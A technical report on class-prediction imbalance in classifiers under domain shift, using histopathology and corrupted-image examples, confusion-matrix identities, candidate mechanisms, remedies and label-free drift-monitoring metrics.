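# Class-Prediction Imbalance in Classifiers under Domain Shift

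## What class-prediction imbalance is

A classifier assigns each input, such as an image or a passage of text, to one of a fixed list of classes. Class-prediction imbalance is a gap between how often a classifier predicts each class and how often that class truly occurs in the same data. It often arises when people train a classifier on data from one place and then run it on data from another. The classifier may then predict some classes far too often and others hardly at all.

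In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) trained an image network to tell tumour from normal tissue in small patches of microscope slides from one hospital (Hospital 2), then ran it on patches from another (Hospital 5). Tumour made up 50.4% of the new patches, but the network predicted tumour for only 15.0%, so it missed at least 70% of the tumour patches. It also predicted too little tumour on patches from Hospital 4, but by a smaller margin. The table gives these shares, along with two cases from a network that sorts everyday photographs into 1,000 classes, all measured before any adaptation to the new data.

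| Trained on → applied to | Class | True share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 2 → Hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% |
| | Tumour | 50.2% | 37.2% |
| Hospital 2 → Hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% |
| | Tumour | 50.4% | 15.0% |
| Clear photographs → heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% |
| | Other 999 classes (median) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Clear photographs → moderate noise | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% |
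| | Other 999 classes (median) | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The photographs come from ImageNet-C, a test set that *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) introduced. It applies artificial damage such as fog, at five levels of severity, to ImageNet's validation images. In heavy fog the network labelled a quarter of all images "geyser", so at most one geyser prediction in about 130 can have been correct. The median over the other 999 classes did not change, so a median can hide this kind of skew. Noise of medium severity left the distribution of predictions almost flat, so a change in how images look does not always produce a skew.

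The tissue patches make a good test because their classes are balanced. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, cut about 450,000 patches from 50 slides of lymph-node tissue, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. Tissue slides are usually very unbalanced, so the team discarded patches until each hospital had as many tumour patches as normal ones. The 85.0% therefore cannot reflect healthier patients at Hospital 5. Patches from an unfamiliar hospital also do not seem to be simply harder to read. When Koh and colleagues moved one of their test hospital's ten slides into the training data, the average accuracy of their own models on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%.

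### Source, target and shift

The source is the data a team uses to train and validate a model, and the target is the data the model processes in deployment. Domain shift is any difference between the two in how inputs look, for example because of a new scanner, another camera or a different style of writing. For the five hospitals, the main difference is probably the stain that laboratories use to colour the tissue, based on earlier work that Koh and colleagues cite.

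Two narrower terms, covariate shift and label shift, specify what changes and what stays fixed. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs x changes, but the probability of each true class y given the input, p(y|x), does not. Label shift is a change in the class priors p(y), the true shares of the classes in a population, while the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), stays the same. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) treats these as the two most important types of shift.

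Whether covariate shift or label shift holds matters in practice, as *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) shows with the example of a cough. A cough is normally weak evidence of pneumonia, but during an epidemic someone with a cough is much more likely to have it. This means p(y|x) has changed, so a method that assumes covariate shift will go wrong. People with pneumonia still cough about as much as before, so label shift remains a fair description.

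A new stain, by contrast, violates the label-shift assumption because it changes how tumours look. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) deals mainly with covariate shifts and includes stain differences among its examples. This is reasonable, since the stain doesn't change whether the tissue is a tumour. But the paper also points out that a fixed p(y|x) is not very informative once the inputs fall outside the range the model trained on. A purple patch may have the same correct label as a pink one, but the model had no training data from which to learn this.

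### From scores to a confusion matrix

A neural classifier computes a score for each class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

A classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. The predicted class distribution is the fraction of inputs predicted as each class, and the prediction histogram is a bar chart of it. This distribution doesn't show how close each decision was. For example, a two-class model that gave every patch a 60% probability of being normal would have a predicted class distribution of 100% normal.

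The histogram also hides which inputs went where. A confusion matrix restores that by giving, for each true class, the share of its members that the model assigned to each predicted class. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* has a small example, in counts:

| | Predicted tumour | Predicted non-tumour |
|---|---|---|
| True tumour | 18 | 1 |
| True non-tumour | 6 | 452 |

Recall is the share of a class's true members that the model finds. Here it finds 18 of 19 tumours, so recall for tumours is 94.7%. Precision is the share of predictions of a class that are correct. Of the model's 24 tumour predictions, 18 are correct, so precision is 75%. The model predicts tumour for 5.0% of cases, while 4.0% are actually tumours, which is a small class-prediction imbalance.

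Plain accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, is 98.5% here and mostly reflects performance on the large class. Balanced accuracy, the average recall across classes with each class counting equally, is 96.7%. The gap can be much larger. The glossary describes a city with 25 days of snow in a century and a model that predicts "no snow" every day. The model's accuracy is 99.93%, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss. For a network trained on Hospital 2, Nielen and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 98.9% on held-out patches from that hospital and 64.2% at Hospital 5.

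The total variation distance measures the gap between two distributions as half the sum of the absolute differences between their class shares. Between the true and predicted shares, it is 13.0 percentage points at Hospital 4 and 35.4 at Hospital 5. A model's error rate cannot be lower than this distance, because each wrong prediction moves only one input from one class's count to another's. The network therefore got at least 35.4% of the Hospital 5 patches wrong. Lu and colleagues derive this bound for their own measure of the gap, which equals the total variation distance when each input has a single class label.

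The bound is much less useful for rare classes. In the snow example, the distance is under a tenth of a percentage point even though the model never detects a snowy day. For a rare class, it is more useful to compare the predicted and true shares of that class directly.

### Other names for it

Nielen and colleagues call the skew "prediction bias", as do several earlier papers on adapting models after deployment. The *Classification* unit of Google's machine-learning course uses the same term for the mean of a model's predictions minus the mean of the true labels. If the predictions are probabilities, this difference can be much smaller than the skew in predicted classes. Suppose a model gives every patch a 60% chance of being normal, and half the patches are normal. Its prediction bias in Google's sense is 10 percentage points, but its predicted class distribution is off by 50 because it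 classifies every patch as normal.

Lu and colleagues use the term "pseudo-label shift", where a pseudo-label is a model's own prediction used in place of a true label. In work on language models, *RBCorr* (2026) uses the terms "response bias" and "label bias" and measures them from the proportions of each answer. In its tests, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters never answered "2" on one family of questions. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) uses "label collapse", and also "label prior" for a model's pull towards one answer word even when the prompt contains no examples. This label prior is a property of the model and is easily confused with a class prior, which is a property of the population.

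"Bias" is also ambiguous because it means unfair treatment in one literature and the constant term of an equation in another. From here on, this report uses "class-prediction imbalance" in place of all these names because it has only one meaning.

### Uneven data, changed data and a skewed model

Class imbalance means that the classes in a dataset occur at different rates, as with 19 tumours among 477 cases. If a model predicts tumour for 4% of those cases, its histogram of predictions is uneven, but it has no class-prediction imbalance because it predicts tumours at the rate they occur.

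The class frequencies can also change after deployment. Lipton and colleagues imagine a hospital that trains a pneumonia detector in August on chest X-rays, 0.1% of which show the disease. For months the model flags about 0.1% of patients, but in January it flags 5%. If an outbreak has begun, most of that rise reflects a real increase in pneumonia, and forcing the predictions back to their August frequencies would hide it. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the true rate would be even higher than 5%, since a model trained when pneumonia was rare should underestimate it in doubtful cases.

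At Hospital 5, the class frequencies stayed the same but the model's errors changed. Its predictions split 85 to 15 on patches that Koh and colleagues had balanced by design. Someone running the tissue classifier without labels would see a large shift in the predicted class frequencies, much as the pneumonia team would in January, but the two cases call for nearly opposite responses.

### What determines the predicted shares

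A short identity explains why a histogram alone cannot settle which case applies. Let π_j be the true share of class j, and let C_ij be the share of class j's members that the model assigns to class i. Every input that the model labels i has some true class, so adding up over the true classes gives

predicted share of class i = C_i1 π₁ + C_i2 π₂ + … + C_iK π_K

In matrix form, the predicted class shares are Cπ, where C is the confusion matrix with one column per true class and π is the vector of true class shares. This is the law of total probability, so it holds for any classifier on any data, whatever the kind of shift.

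Epidemiologists have worked with the two-class version since at least the 1970s. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply it to a rapid HIV test. Of 225 pregnant women in an East African study, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. Separate validation data put the test's recall at 94.1% for infected people and 96.9% for uninfected people. Those figures are consistent with a true prevalence of 2.4%:

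0.941 × 2.4% + 0.031 × 97.6% ≈ 2.3% + 3.0% = 5.3%

The estimate is very rough, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, but it illustrates the problem. Even with recall above 94% for both classes, the test would give twice the true prevalence, and more than half of its positives would be false. This happens because the infection is so rare that 3.1% of the uninfected group outnumbers 94.1% of the infected group. A predicted share equals the true share only when there are as many false positives as false negatives, which for a rare class requires extremely few false positives. Moreo notes more generally that estimating class shares by counting predictions gives biased answers under label shift.

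The same identity shows how two different events can produce the same histogram of predictions. Suppose a hypothetical tissue model has 99% recall on both classes and half the source patches are tumour, so it predicts 50% normal. At a hospital where 85.7% of patches are truly normal, the model with unchanged recalls predicts 85% normal and is right 99% of the time. It also predicts 85% normal at a hospital where half the patches are normal but a new stain has cut its tumour recall to 29%, though its accuracy there is only 64%.

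With S for source and T for target, the change in predicted shares splits exactly into two parts:

C_T π_T − C_S π_S = C_S (π_T − π_S) + (C_T − C_S) π_T

The term C_S (π_T − π_S) comes from the change in true class shares, and the term (C_T − C_S) π_T comes from the change in the model's pattern of errors. Under label shift, the inputs within each class look the same as before, so a fixed model makes errors at the same rates and the error term is zero, as Lipton and colleagues prove. Under domain shift, the error term may not be zero. In the tissue data, the true shares are about even at every hospital, so essentially all of the change in predicted class shares must come from the errors. Nielen and colleagues attribute this change to clusters of tumour and normal patches merging in the network's internal representation, and find that some methods of adapting the model then make the skew worse.

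The identity can also be used to check published figures. Another table in the same paper gives a balanced accuracy of 92.2% at Hospital 4 for a network of the same design trained on Hospital 2. On evenly split patches, a model with that accuracy could predict at most about 58% normal, even if all its errors were tumor patches labeled normal. The histogram shows 62.8%. The balanced accuracy and the histogram therefore cannot describe the same model on the same patches, and combining them to calculate each class's recall would be unwise.

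A stable histogram of predicted classes does not prove that the model still performs well, because changes in the class proportions and in the model's errors can cancel out. If tumours rose to 80% of the patches while the hypothetical model's tumour recall fell to 62%, it would still predict tumour for about half of all patches, as it did at the source.

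## Why a classifier favours some classes after a shift

A shift can lower accuracy without favouring any class. Predictions become skewed only when the classifier mistakes one class for another more often than the reverse. Several mechanisms can cause this skew, and they often occur together. Distinguishing them is useful because some preserve the model's ordering of inputs, which makes the skew easy to correct.

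### A common offset

Suppose a two-class model gives each input one score and predicts "positive" when the score is above 0. The two classes are equally common. Within each class, scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the mean is −1 for true negatives and +1 for true positives. A new scanner then adds 1.5 to every score.

| | Before the shift | After the shift | After moving the threshold to 1.5 |
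|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted positive | 50.0% | 84.3% | 50.0% |
| Recall, positives | 84.1% | 99.4% | 84.1% |
| Recall, negatives | 84.1% | 30.9% | 84.1% |
| Accuracy | 84.1% | 65.1% | 84.1% |
| ROC-AUC | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% |

The ROC-AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. Every score moved by the same amount, so the order of the inputs and the ROC-AUC did not change, and moving the threshold by 1.5 completely reverses the effect of the shift.

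With more than two classes, an offset is a constant that the shift adds to one class's logit on every input. Offsets only have an effect if they differ between classes, because softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits.

Image corruption can plausibly produce such offsets. *Panda* (Deng, Bao and colleagues, 2025) studies CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing its feature vector with one vector per class name. Noise or blur adds a component to the image's features, which favours a class if it points towards that class's vector. If the added component n is the same for every image, it adds a constant offset, the dot product n·t, to the score of a class with vector t. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs in ten classes, every type of corruption widened the gap between the true class shares and CLIP's average predicted probabilities. Subtracting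 an estimate of the shared component narrowed the gap.

Real corruption also varies from image to image, and this variation lowers accuracy without skewing the predictions. Deng and colleagues analyse a one-dimensional case in which the true class is the sign of a standard normal variable and corruption adds independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation s. Accuracy is then 1/2 + arctan(1/s)/π. It falls from 100% without noise to 75% at s = 1, but the predictions still split evenly between the classes. The skew therefore comes from the average amount a shift adds to the scores, while variation around that average changes how the images rank.

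Comparing the ROC-AUC with balanced accuracy gives a rough idea of which effect dominates. For the tissue patches, Nielen and colleagues report an average ROC-AUC of 97.0% and an average balanced accuracy of 87.4% over all 20 pairs of source and target hospitals, before any adaptation. The shift damaged the ranking less than the decisions, as an offset would. On a collection of mammogram datasets, the two averages were 61.3% and 59.4%. Chance is 50% for both measures, so the ranking was too poor for a better threshold to help much.

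### Clusters that drift over a fixed boundary

An image network has a featuriser, which turns the image into a feature vector, and a final classifier, which divides the space of feature vectors into one region per class. Training on source data gathers each class into a fairly compact cluster and places the region boundaries in the gaps between clusters.

Nielen and colleagues argue that domain shift moves the clusters while the boundaries stay where training put them. Some clusters hardly move, but others drift towards a neighbour and partly cross the boundary, so the classifier assigns the members that crossed to the neighbouring class. They find that, for the network moved from Hospital 2 to Hospital 5, more than half of the tumour patches had crossed into the normal cluster before adaptation began.

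Their pictures of this are two-dimensional maps of a space with far more dimensions, which distorts distances, so they illustrate the merging but don't measure it. The crossing clearly happened, since the network missed at least 70% of the tumour patches.

A variant of the scoring example shows why merging is harder to repair. The negatives keep a mean of −1, but the mean of the positives drifts from +1 to −0.5. The model now predicts positive for 23.4% of inputs, and its accuracy is 57.5%. The best possible threshold, −0.75, raises accuracy only to 59.9%, because the ROC-AUC has dropped to 63.8%. A new threshold can correct for the −0.75 shift in the midpoint between the classes, but not for the distance between them shrinking from 2 to 0.5.

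It is an inference that the ranking collapsed like this at Hospital 5, because the published ROC-AUC of 97.0% is an average over all the hospital pairs. Many of those pairs were easy, so the average could be this high even if one pair was badly merged.

The per-pair accuracies do show that Hospital 5's slides are not inherently confusing. These are balanced accuracies on held-out patches for networks of one design:

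| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | Hospital 5 | 79.7% |
| Hospital 2 | Hospital 5 | 64.2% |
| Hospital 3 | Hospital 5 | 96.4% |
| Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 | 62.1% |
| Hospital 5 | Hospital 2 | 90.0% |

A network trained at Hospital 3 classifies Hospital 5's patches almost as well as its own. Performance drops much less when a network trained at Hospital 5 is tested on Hospital 2 than in the reverse direction. Merging therefore depends on which features the network learned from the source data, and a measure of how different two hospitals' patches look would not be enough to predict it.

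Merging should be detectable from the model's confidence. Nielen and colleagues show that the entropy of the output probabilities, a measure of the model's uncertainty, is highest near the boundary, and they argue that wrongly reassigned inputs cluster there. The favoured class would then contain many uncertain predictions. But the model would be confidently wrong about inputs that have drifted well past the boundary, so filtering out uncertain predictions would miss those errors.

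The surplus of "geyser" predictions in fog may have a similar origin. Nielen and colleagues suggest that fog makes images resemble geysers, which moves their features towards the geyser region. They call this explanation plausible, and pictures of geysers do tend to be full of white steam, but it remains their conjecture. It could be tested by checking whether the average change that fog makes to an image's features points towards the geyser class. Another test is whether the favoured class changes with the type of corruption. If severe noise and severe blur also produced a large surplus of "geyser" predictions, resemblance to steam would be a poor explanation.

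### Outputs that approach a constant

A network may also respond to unfamiliar inputs by falling back on roughly the same output for all of them. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, call this output the optimal constant solution. It is the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input:

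f* = argmin over f of (1/N) Σ L(f, y_i)

Here L is the loss and y_i are the N training labels. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the constant prediction that minimises the average training loss is the list of class shares in the training data. A network trained on 90% normal and 10% tumour patches would tend towards probabilities of 90% and 10%, whatever the input.

Kang and colleagues attribute this to how a network's layers process unfamiliar inputs. Each layer multiplies its incoming features by a weight matrix and adds a bias, a constant that doesn't depend on the input. After training, the weight matrices respond mainly to the small set of directions that training features occupy. Features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside those directions, so the multiplication produces a shorter vector. This shrinkage accumulates across layers until the biases have more influence on the output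 than the input does. When the team set the features at a late layer to zero, so that only the biases contributed, the output closely matched the class shares in the training data. They saw these patterns in small networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, and the same trends in a larger ImageNet network.

A version of the result has also been proved for simplified networks, where the final bias depends only on the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. The bias therefore approximates the constant solution only if those examples have about the same class mix as the whole training set. The proof doesn't establish this condition, which could easily fail when one class is much harder to classify than another.

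The main experiments used eight training datasets. Six had class labels: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, a set of household objects, two sets of living and non-living things, and Amazon reviews. The other two, skin-lesion images and faces, had the network predict a number. The shifts included artificial damage, sketches, artistic renditions and new subtypes of familiar classes.

To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, the team trained a simple model to tell it from the training data. A score of 0.5 meant the two were indistinguishable, and 1 meant perfect separation. For classifiers, the team used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to measure how far each output was from the training class shares. They then averaged this distance over the test set. Outputs moved closer to the training class shares as the unfamiliarity score rose, and the trend was fairly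 consistent across datasets.

The text result deserves less weight than the rest. To make the shift stronger, the team kept only the new Amazon reviews that the model had misclassified. Models are often less sure when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have brought the outputs closer to the constant. Kang and colleagues also point out two limits of their measures. The distance is informative only when the compared test sets have about the same class mix, and a harmless subset of the training data can look very unfamiliar if it over-represents one feature.

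They also found exceptions. Handwritten digits with adversarial changes, which an attacker computes to mislead the network, produced longer feature vectors and outputs further from the constant. Blurring face images moved the outputs of an age-estimation network towards the constant, but adding impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) moved them away from it. The network's age estimates rose as the noise increased. The team suspects the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

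#### What this implies for the predicted class

Kang and colleagues measured probabilities, so the effect on predicted classes is an inference. If the outputs approach the training shares and those shares are unequal, the top prediction should become the most common training class. This changes the histogram of predicted classes much more than it changes the probabilities. For example, the model that gave every patch a 60% chance of being normal would predict normal for every patch. If 60% of the patches really were normal, a check on average probabilities would miss this skew.

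The predictions can become badly skewed long before the outputs reach the constant. For example, if the original scores still have means of −1 and +1 but positives make up only 10% of both the training and the deployment data, an ideal model's log-odds for "positive" are 2s − 2.2, where s is the score and −2.2 is the logarithm of the 1-to-9 training ratio of positives to negatives. If a shift halves the part that depends on the input, the log-odds become s − 2.2. The recall of positives then falls from 46.1% to 11.6%, and the share of examples predicted positive falls from 6.2% to 1.2%, against a true share of 10%. The recall of negatives does not fall, because weaker evidence makes the model more likely to classify them as negative.

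In this idealised case the inputs keep their ranking, so lowering the threshold would recover the lost positives. Once the input-dependent part of the score has disappeared, every input gets the same score, and no threshold can separate positives from negatives.

When the training classes are equally common, the constant output gives them nearly equal probabilities, so very small differences in the biases determine which class is predicted. All the weakly represented inputs could then be assigned to the same arbitrary class. This is a possible alternative explanation for the geyser predictions, since ImageNet's classes are close to equal in size. If this is correct, the classifier should have low confidence in those predictions and favour a similar class under other severe corruptions.

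#### Later evidence

Studies of out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike the training data, support parts of the mechanism. In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025), a network trained on CIFAR-10 with ordinary cross-entropy produced shorter feature vectors for pictures of house numbers than for familiar photographs, which is consistent with feature vectors shrinking under shift. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that the top logit is lower and the remaining logits are higher on unfamiliar inputs, both for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and for two versions of CLIP. This makes the outputs flatter, as a return to equal class shares would require.

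*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing the inference about top predictions. It examines three methods for detecting unfamiliar images, using a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class had 100 times as many training images as its smallest. When the detectors missed unfamiliar images, the classifiers mostly assigned them to the largest classes. But these images showed new kinds of object, so no class would have been correct. A tumour with an unfamiliar stain still has a correct class and probably keeps some of its usual features, so the bias towards the common class may be weaker there.

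The support for a return to a constant output is weaker for a newer type of model. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) study networks that classify rows of a data table after reading labelled examples, without retraining. Their method for detecting harmful shifts is based on an intuitive argument that such a network is less sure of its predictions on shifted inputs. They prove that the method's signal differs on average between familiar and severely shifted inputs, but the theorem's condition did not hold on any of the ten benchmarks where they estimated it. Lower confidence is consistent with a return to a constant output, but neither the argument nor the theorem shows that this happens.

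The tendency to revert is not universal. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) discuss networks whose outputs keep growing outside the training range. One small network learned to compute x² between −3 and 3, and its output continued in nearly straight lines on both sides. They argue that the results of Kang and colleagues apply where inputs have many dimensions, normalisation layers limit the features and softmax limits the outputs. This interprets existing results without a new test, but it implies that reversion is plausible in most image and text classifiers.

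Softmax alone doesn't guarantee that a network's signal weakens on unfamiliar inputs. Rocha and colleagues review earlier proofs that networks with a common type of activation, the rectified linear unit, can become arbitrarily confident far from their training data. These proofs are compatible with the theory in Kang and colleagues because that theory assumes inputs of limited size, such as pixel values. There is good evidence that unfamiliar inputs often weaken a network's signal, but only indirect support for the claim that this leads to a large excess of majority-class predictions under domain shift.

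### Unequal training classes

Class shares in the training data affect predictions even when inputs look normal. Tian, Glaser and colleagues (2020), in *Posterior Re-calibration for Imbalanced Datasets*, explain this with Bayes' rule. The probability that a source-trained model should give class y for input x is

P_S(y|x) ∝ f_S(x|y) P_S(y)

where f_S(x|y) describes what members of the class look like and P_S(y) is the class's share of the training data. In logarithms, training adds log P_S(y) to each class's logit. This is why the ideal model in the 90-to-10 example predicted the rare class only 6.2% of the time before any shift. When the evidence is weak, the common class is the safer guess, and a model that aims for overall accuracy should make it.

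A balanced training set can cause the opposite skew. A model that learned the same two score distributions from equal numbers of each class would put its threshold at 0. If only 10% of deployment inputs were positive, it would label 22.7% of all inputs positive. *DirPA* (2026) addresses this kind of mismatch in crop classification, where training sets with a few examples per class are usually balanced, but a few crops dominate the actual fields.

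Under label shift, if the model has learned the source probabilities exactly, the optimal correction is to multiply each class's probability by P_T(y)/P_S(y), its target share divided by its training share, and pick the class with the largest result. Tian and colleagues prove this but warn that real models only approximate those probabilities, so the full factor can be too strong. When earlier researchers applied it to image segmentation, which assigns a class to each pixel, small classes gained many false positives. Tian and colleagues therefore raise the factor to a power that they tune on validation data.

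Domain shift also breaks the label-shift assumption. Halving the input-dependent part of the log-odds left the training term unchanged, which doubled that term's relative influence. The right correction for such a model depends on how much signal remains, which can't be determined from class shares alone.

A confusion matrix makes this kind of skew easy to recognise. *Making Reliable and Flexible Decisions in Long-tailed Classification* (2025) defines a "false head rate", the share of inputs from rare classes that the model assigns to common ones. The paper applies it to class-imbalanced data without domain shift, but if labels are available for both source and target data, comparing the rate on each would show whether the model favours common classes more after a shift.

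### Cues tied to one class

A classifier can learn any feature that correlates with a class in its training data, including a background or a mark from a particular scanner. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) separates an input's causal features, whose relation to the class stays stable, from its non-causal features, and models domain shift as a change in the non-causal ones. A model that relies on non-causal features then becomes unreliable. This general argument about accuracy doesn't by itself imply that the model will predict any class more often.

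We can calculate when a cue would produce a skew. Suppose the classes are again equally common, the scores are the original ones, and a scanner mark appears on 90% of positive images and 10% of negative ones in the source domain. Within each class, the mark is independent of the score. An ideal model uses both the score and the mark, adding 2.2 to the log-odds when the mark is present and subtracting 2.2 when it is absent.

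| Where the mark appears | Predicted positive | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of positives, 10% of negatives (source) | 50.0% | 93.0% |
| Every target image | 76.1% | 72.1% |
| No target image | 23.9% | 72.1% |
| A random half of target images | 50.0% | 72.1% |

The three target cases have equal accuracy, but only two skew the histogram of predicted classes. When every image has the mark, or none does, the cue shifts every score by the same amount, and a new threshold restores accuracy to 84.1%, the best possible without the cue. When the mark appears at random, the cue raises some scores and lowers others, so no single threshold helps, although separate thresholds for marked and unmarked images would.

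The evidence that such cues cause skews in practice is weaker than for the other mechanisms. In the face experiment by Kang and colleagues, added texture pushed the estimated ages in a consistent direction, but the network was predicting a number rather than a class, and the wrinkle explanation is a guess. Deng and colleagues measured a skew in CLIP and attributed it to corruption patterns acting as accidental cues for particular classes. For backgrounds and scanner marks, the calculation shows only what could happen, so an auditor would have to check the particular model, for instance by comparing its predictions on images with and without the mark.

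### Which remedies could work

The histogram alone rarely identifies the mechanism, because a surplus of "normal" predictions is consistent with every row below. Checking for most of the other traces requires at least a small labelled sample from the target domain.

| Mechanism | Trace | Remedy that could work |
|---|---|---|
| Common offset | Balanced accuracy falls but ROC-AUC holds | Move the threshold, or add a constant to each class's logit |
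| Merged clusters | ROC-AUC falls too; errors run from one class into a particular neighbour, many of them near the boundary | Change the features by adapting or retraining the model; a new threshold recovers only part of the loss |
| Reversion to a constant | Confidence falls, different inputs get similar outputs, and the commonest training class gains | Correct for training class shares while some ranking remains; otherwise withhold the prediction |
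| Unequal training classes | Rare classes have low recall even on source data | Reweight by target shares over training shares, with the strength tuned on validation data |
| Cue tied to one class | Errors differ between inputs with and without the cue | Use a new threshold if the cue is on all inputs or none; otherwise use separate thresholds, remove the cue or retrain |

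## Reading the predicted class distribution without labels

A deployed model produces predictions immediately, but true labels usually arrive late or not at all. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) notes that this makes many early methods of detecting shift unusable, because they need labels. To check the predicted class distribution, which requires no labels, a team picks a reference distribution and a window of recent inputs, counts the predictions for each class in the window, and measures the distance between the two distributions. The team then tests whether chance could explain the distance and inspects the classes whose predicted shares changed most.

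### Choosing a reference and a window

The best default reference for the predicted class distribution is the distribution of the model's own predictions on held-out source data. Any skew the model had on source data affects both distributions, so a gap between them means something has changed since validation.

Comparing the predicted class proportions with a known class prior, such as the even split that Koh and colleagues built into the tissue data, shows how far they are from the true proportions. A known prior also makes it possible to bound the model's errors, but few deployments have one. If the source data is gone, predictions from an earlier period of deployment can serve as a baseline, though this comparison won't reveal any skew that was there from the first day. If Hospital 5 had run the tissue model for a year, the histogram would have shown about 85% normal every month, so comparing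 one month with another would not have revealed the problem.

A longer window gives less noisy estimates but mixes in older data, as Lipton and colleagues describe. If a new scanner supplied only the last tenth of the inputs, the gap it causes would shrink to a tenth. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, measured a similar effect on two sets of small images. With 1,000 inputs, their best detector caught 84% of simulated shifts that affected every image, but only 54% of those that affected one image in ten. If the team knows which scanner or site produced each input, using a separate window for each source avoids this dilution.

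### Counting predictions or averaging probabilities

A team can measure the predicted class distribution by counting top predictions or by averaging each class's probability over the window. *Train Test Prediction Drift*, from the documentation of the monitoring tool Deepchecks, describes a check that uses the number of images per class. Counts match what the model's users receive, and the bounds on error apply only to counts.

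Counts of predicted classes change only when a decision changes, so the average predicted probability can give an earlier warning of a shift. Suppose a tissue model assigns a 95% probability of "normal" to normal patches and 5% to tumour patches, with equal numbers of each. If a new stain raises the 5% to 30%, every decision stays the same and the model still predicts normal for 50% of patches, but the average probability of "normal" rises from 50% to 62.5%.

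Average probabilities can also understate a skew, as in the earlier 60% example. They help most with rare classes because, as Lipton and colleagues point out, a model may never rank a rare class first, which leaves its count at zero even if its average probability rises. Tracking both counts and averages takes almost no extra computation.

A team should test its prediction-drift alarm before relying on it, and the test must change the model's inputs. The example in the Deepchecks documentation tries to create drift by relabelling most images of the digit 0 as 1, but this cannot affect the predictions, because the images stay the same and the model never receives the labels.

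### Choosing a distance

Let q_i be the reference share of class i, r_i its share in a window of n predictions, and m_i the average of the two. Four measures are common:

- Total variation: ½ Σ |r_i − q_i|
- Chi-squared: n Σ (r_i − q_i)² / q_i
- Jensen-Shannon divergence: ½ Σ r_i ln(r_i/m_i) + ½ Σ q_i ln(q_i/m_i)
- Population stability index (PSI): Σ (r_i − q_i) ln(r_i/q_i)

The table applies them to three cases with 1,000 predictions each. The hospital rows use the published predicted shares and an exactly even reference.

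| Change in predicted shares | Total variation | Chi-squared | Jensen-Shannon | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4: normal, 50% → 62.8% | 12.8% | 66 | 0.008 | 0.07 |
| Hospital 5: normal, 50% → 85% | 35.0% | 490 | 0.073 | 0.61 |
| Rare class: 1% → 0% | 1.0% | 10 | 0.003 | infinite |

Total variation is the easiest to interpret because it is the share of predictions that would have to change class to match the reference distribution. But it barely changes when a rare class disappears, as in the snow example. Chi-squared divides each squared difference by the reference share, which gives rare classes more weight. It also grows in proportion to n, so its raw values are comparable only between windows of equal size.

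Jensen-Shannon divergence never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69), even when a class is empty. PSI becomes infinite if a class is empty in only one of the two distributions, so anyone using it has to merge small classes or add a small constant to the counts.

For small changes, PSI is roughly chi-squared divided by n, and Jensen-Shannon divergence is roughly an eighth of that. The three therefore rank small changes in nearly the same order, and the choice between them matters mainly for large changes and rare classes. Total variation works well for reporting, and chi-squared for testing.

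*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes PSI as close to an industry standard in credit scoring. PSI is usually interpreted using fixed thresholds. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives a rule of thumb that a value below 0.1 means a very slight change and a value above 0.2 a significant one. By this rule the change at Hospital 4 is very slight, yet the network must have misclassified at least 13% of the patches there. Du Pisanie and colleagues find such rules hard to justify statistically, and this case suggests they can also be too lenient for a classifier.

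### How much distance chance produces

Even if nothing has changed, a finite window will not match the reference exactly. *Discrete Distribution Estimation under Local Privacy* (2016) gives an approximation for the expected sum of absolute differences between true and observed shares. Halving it gives the expected total variation distance:

expected distance ≈ ½ Σ √(2p_i(1 − p_i) / (πn))

Here p_i is the probability that the model predicts class i. The observed share of class i has a standard deviation of √(p_i(1 − p_i)/n), and a roughly normal variable lies on average √(2/π) standard deviations from its mean. Multiplying the two gives each term in the sum.

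| Equally common classes | Inputs | Expected distance from chance | Inputs needed to reduce it to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1.3% | 1,600 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 3.8% | 14,300 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 12.6% | 1.6 million |

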